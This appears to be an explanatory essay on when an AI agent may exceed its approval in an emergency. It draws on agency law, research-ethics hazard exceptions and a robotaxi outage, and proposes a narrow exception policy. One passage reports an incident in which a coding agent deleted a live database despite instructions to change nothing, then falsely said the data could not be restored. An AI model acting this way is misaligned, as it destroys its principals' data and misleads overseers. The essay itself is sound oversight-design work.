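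According to a Lumen Learning textbook, an agent may exceed its normal authority if the circumstances are unforeseen, contacting the principal is impracticable, and the action is reasonably necessary to prevent substantial loss. An agent that can reach the principal must therefore ask first, even if the answer seems obvious.

English law has a related doctrine called agency of necessity. Vollans, in *Global Technology and Modern Commercial Agency of Necessity*, traces it to ships' masters who ran short of money in foreign ports and could not get instructions from the owners. A master could sell cargo or pledge the ship to continue the voyage. Vollans argues that the main obstacle to using the doctrine today is the strict test of whether the action was necessary, rather than the existence of phones and email. The manager's silence does not satisfy that test.

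Two examples show what the test excludes. Under *Section 189 of The Indian Contract Act, 1872*, an agent told to send food from Calcutta to Cuttack may sell it in Calcutta if it would spoil on the way. LawTeacher's *An agency may arise by necessity contract law essay* describes an English case, Prager v Blatspiel, in which a dealer sold furs held for a buyer who could not be reached because of the wartime occupation of Romania. The furs were not going to spoil, and the court found no necessity for the sale because they were rising in value and the buyer was willing to wait.

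An emergency doesn't justify every sensible expense connected with it. The Arkansas Supreme Court (1923) accepted that a foreman may act for a distant employer when a worker is injured and the need is extremely urgent, but refused to extend this authority to a foreman who hired an undertaker after a worker had died. Somebody had to arrange the burial, but the foreman was no longer preventing the harm that gave him emergency powers.

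These rules are only a guide for AI agents, since the Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons. A human agent who exceeds their authority may have to compensate the principal, as Singapore Law Watch's *Law of Agency* explains. A company can't recover its loss from software, though it may have a claim against the developer.

### Why approval in the morning may not work

The agent might buy the laptops and rely on the manager to approve the purchase when she wakes up. The law calls this later approval ratification. Under Singapore law, the principal must adopt the whole contract within a reasonable time and can't keep only the favourable parts. If an act must be done by a deadline, the principal can't ratify it after the deadline. For example, if an agent without authority exercises a 14-day option to buy property, the principal has to ratify within the 14 days. Similarly,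 if the laptop offer expired at 1am, the manager may be unable to ratify the purchase at 8am.

The deadline protects the seller. Without one, the manager could wait to see how laptop prices moved, then keep the purchase if they rose and reject it if they fell. The contract may also bind the company even if she objects. This can happen if the company's own conduct made the agent appear to have authority, for example by letting it place orders with that supplier before. If the agent buys first and asks later, both sides may be unsure whether they have a contract.

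### The exception for hazards in research

US rules on research with human participants make a much narrower exception. An institutional review board approves each study's plan in advance, and 45 CFR 46.108 bars researchers from changing an approved study without the board's review. WCG, a company that runs such boards, quotes the exception from a matching Food and Drug Administration rule: "except where necessary to eliminate apparent immediate hazards to the human subjects".

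HHS's *Attachment C*, a recommendation by a committee that advises the US health department, reserves this exception for responses to a perceived hazard, such as an unexpected serious reaction to a drug, when there is no time to ask. Changes that researchers make for convenience still need review first, even though they may be harmless. One example is admitting a volunteer who turned 61 a week before screening, when the study accepts people aged 20 to 60. Another is shortening a 14-day break from medication to 12 days so that somebody can join despite a holiday.

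The committee also discusses a participant who phones to say that a snowstorm will keep her from tomorrow's visit. It sees little point in asking the board to approve this change, since the visit will be missed whatever the board decides. The researcher should report it instead. The agent likewise can't prevent the supplier's cancellation and can only report it, but the manager still has to decide whether to buy from someone else.

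HHS requires review before researchers revise a consent form, even to describe a newly discovered risk, unless the hazard is immediate. When researchers use this exception, Johns Hopkins Medicine's *103.9 Organization Policy on Review of Changes in Approved Research* (2025) requires the lead researcher to inform the board promptly, and the board then decides whether the changed study still protects participants. UW–Madison's *Changes to eliminate an apparent immediate hazard to subjects* requires the researcher to explain why the change could not wait. If the change wasn't necessary to eliminate an apparent immediate hazard, in the board's judgment, the board may treat it as a breach of the rules.

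### Preventing harm and saving a bargain

Agency law covers "substantial loss", which could include financial loss, while the research exception covers only hazards to participants. Whoever writes a policy for AI agents has to choose between these two standards, and the laptop order shows why the choice is difficult.

If the agent lets the offer expire, the company still has its €18,000 but no laptops. The cost of waiting is the difference between buying at midnight and buying after the manager wakes up. If the best offer at 8am is €940 per laptop, waiting costs €800. But the loss can be serious if the only other supplier delivers a week late. If each idle employee costs €200 a day, five working days for 20 people cost €20,000, which is more than the price of the laptops.

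The better reason to exclude bargains from the exception is that the seller sets the deadline. A seller who wants a quick sale can make the offer expire in an hour, and a fraudster can choose an hour when nobody will answer. If an expiring offer excused the agent from asking, these people could suspend the reviews that are meant to check them. Food spoilage and equipment failure are harder to arrange, although someone can fake reports of them.

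The company can also plan for a cancelled order. The research committee advises sponsors to build flexibility into the study plan, so that fewer changes need review later. Similarly, the manager could have named a second supplier when she approved the order. She can't plan for every fault that might endanger people or data, so the exception is more useful for those faults.

### Whether an AI agent can recognise an emergency

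The exception also depends on the agent's judgement that harm is close and that waiting would make it worse. Nobody appears to have measured how reliably AI agents make this judgement, and one well-known incident is discouraging. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of university lecture slides, describes how an agent on the coding platform Replit ran a destructive command on a live database in July 2025, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It erased records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies, then wrongly reported that nobody could restore the data.

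This mistake was about the aftermath of an accident and was not a claim of emergency, but the same mistake could mislead an agent deciding whether to act. An agent that wrongly believes a loss is permanent will see an emergency where a person could fix the problem in the morning, and one that wrongly believes its own action is reversible will take too much risk.

Evidence of an emergency should come from a source that neither the agent nor anyone who stands to gain from the change can control, such as a temperature sensor or the database's own error log. An email from a supplier isn't enough. English law has a similar safeguard. Vollans points out that a third party can't rely on an agent's own claims about its authority.

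The policy also needs to define "cannot be reached" in a way that software can check. One unanswered message at midnight isn't enough, because the manager may be asleep. The company could require the agent to phone her, then a named deputy, then an on-call number, and to wait ten minutes for an answer. If nobody is on call, the agent will find everyone unreachable every night, and the exception will apply far more often than it should.

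### When stopping does harm

An agent that stops whenever it is unsure can cause problems while it waits for an answer. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic signals across San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's self-driving taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm the safest choice. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests delayed the answers, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

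Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He blamed the company for lacking the capacity to help so many cars at once and thought it should have suspended the service earlier. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the more serious possibility of hundreds of cars freezing during an earthquake or fire.

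An office agent's requests for approval can pile up just as a car's requests can. If a large supplier collapses and 60 orders go back to one manager, who needs three minutes for each, the last order waits three hours. A plan that relies on asking has to allow for every agent asking at once.

Waymo eventually directed its cars to pull over and park, according to Smart Cities Dive, and later gave them more information about regional power cuts. Parking keeps a stopped car from blocking traffic, as it would if it waited at a junction. The safe default is therefore a particular state that the system should reach, which may take further action.

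The database migration has the same problem, since an agent that stops halfway at an unforeseen error leaves some supplier records unreadable. Restoring the old format from a backup would be safer than stopping, even if the approval mentioned only the new format. Or suppose the company approves an overnight update to a warehouse's fire alarm, and the alarm stops responding afterwards. Rather than leave the building without an alarm until morning, the agent could restore the earlier protection by reinstalling the previous version, and alert the security guard.

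### Deciding beforehand what happens

The UT Austin slides give a firm rule for missing approvals: "Never convert 'operator unavailable' into implied permission." When the software blocks an action, it should return a short packet for the approver with the reason, the current state and a proposed next action that has been prepared but not carried out. The slides also allow a "break-glass" route, an emergency bypass with stronger identity checks, fuller logs and a review afterwards. They are teaching material, not an official standard, but they fit the laptop case well. The agent can prepare the replacement order so that the manager needs only a minute to approve it. If it already has permission to write to suppliers, it can also ask the new supplier to hold the offer until 9am, provided this doesn't commit the company to buying.

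Sometimes the approver has already decided and the missing piece is a fact. Muro, in *After ‘Allow’*, imagines an approved payment of $42,000 to a supplier. Just before the payment runs, the service that reports whether the supplier is under fraud review goes offline. The company doesn't know that anything is wrong, but it can no longer establish that everything is right. Muro proposes that the company fix the response in advance, choosing whether to proceed, re-evaluate, hold, refuse or escalate to a person, so that the agent does not improvise. The proposal is a practitioner's essay without tests. For the company in this example, the responses might be these:

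| Fact the agent cannot check | Response fixed in advance | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the supplier is under fraud review | Hold the payment | Paying late usually costs less than paying a fraudster |
| Whether the first order went through | Look it up before sending anything else | A repeat could buy 40 laptops |
| Whether the repair contract covers a newer model | Ask the manager | She may have other reasons to accept or refuse it |
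| Whether the supplier has moved its head office | Proceed | The order does not depend on it |
| Whether the fire alarm works after its update | Reinstall the previous version and alert the guard | Waiting leaves people unprotected |

"Proceed" is consistent with the rule against implied permission, because somebody with authority chose that response beforehand and the agent infers nothing from silence. A hold needs an end date. If the approval expires while the fraud service is offline, the payment should go back for a new decision.

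### A narrow exception

A company can't list every emergency, but it can list the few things an agent may do in one. The exception could then have these conditions:

1. **Harm:** An independent source shows that people, data or property the company already has will suffer serious harm before anyone can answer.
2. **Contact:** The agent has tried every person on the contact list and waited the required time.
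3. **Action:** The agent takes the smallest step from a fixed list of protective actions, such as pausing a process, restoring a backup or isolating a faulty system. It chooses a reversible step if one will work. Buying goods, paying anyone new and disclosing confidential information are never on the list.
4. **Report:** The agent reports at once to everyone on the contact list, with the evidence and the exact change.
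5. **End:** Its emergency powers stop when the danger passes or an authorised person answers. Putney, in *Section 52 Rights Of Agent In Cases Of Emergency*, an old legal textbook, puts the same limit on human agents.
6. **Review:** A person decides afterwards whether the step was necessary. If it wasn't, the company records a breach of the rule, even if the result was good.

Fixed software should check the conditions wherever it can, because an agent that can declare an emergency by itself can suspend its own limits. Some protective steps can't be undone, such as shutting off power to a machine when that would ruin the batch inside. The company should allow such a step only if it has approved that particular response to that danger, with a cap on the damage.

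The fire alarm meets these conditions if its own monitoring shows the fault and nobody answers. The migration may meet them if the purchasing system has to work overnight. If nobody needs it before 8am, the agent should pause and wait. The midnight laptop offer fails the first condition, because the company loses nothing it already has, and the third, because a purchase is not a protective action. Unless the new supplier agrees to hold the offer, the agent has to let it expire, even if the manager says in the morning that she would have accepted it.
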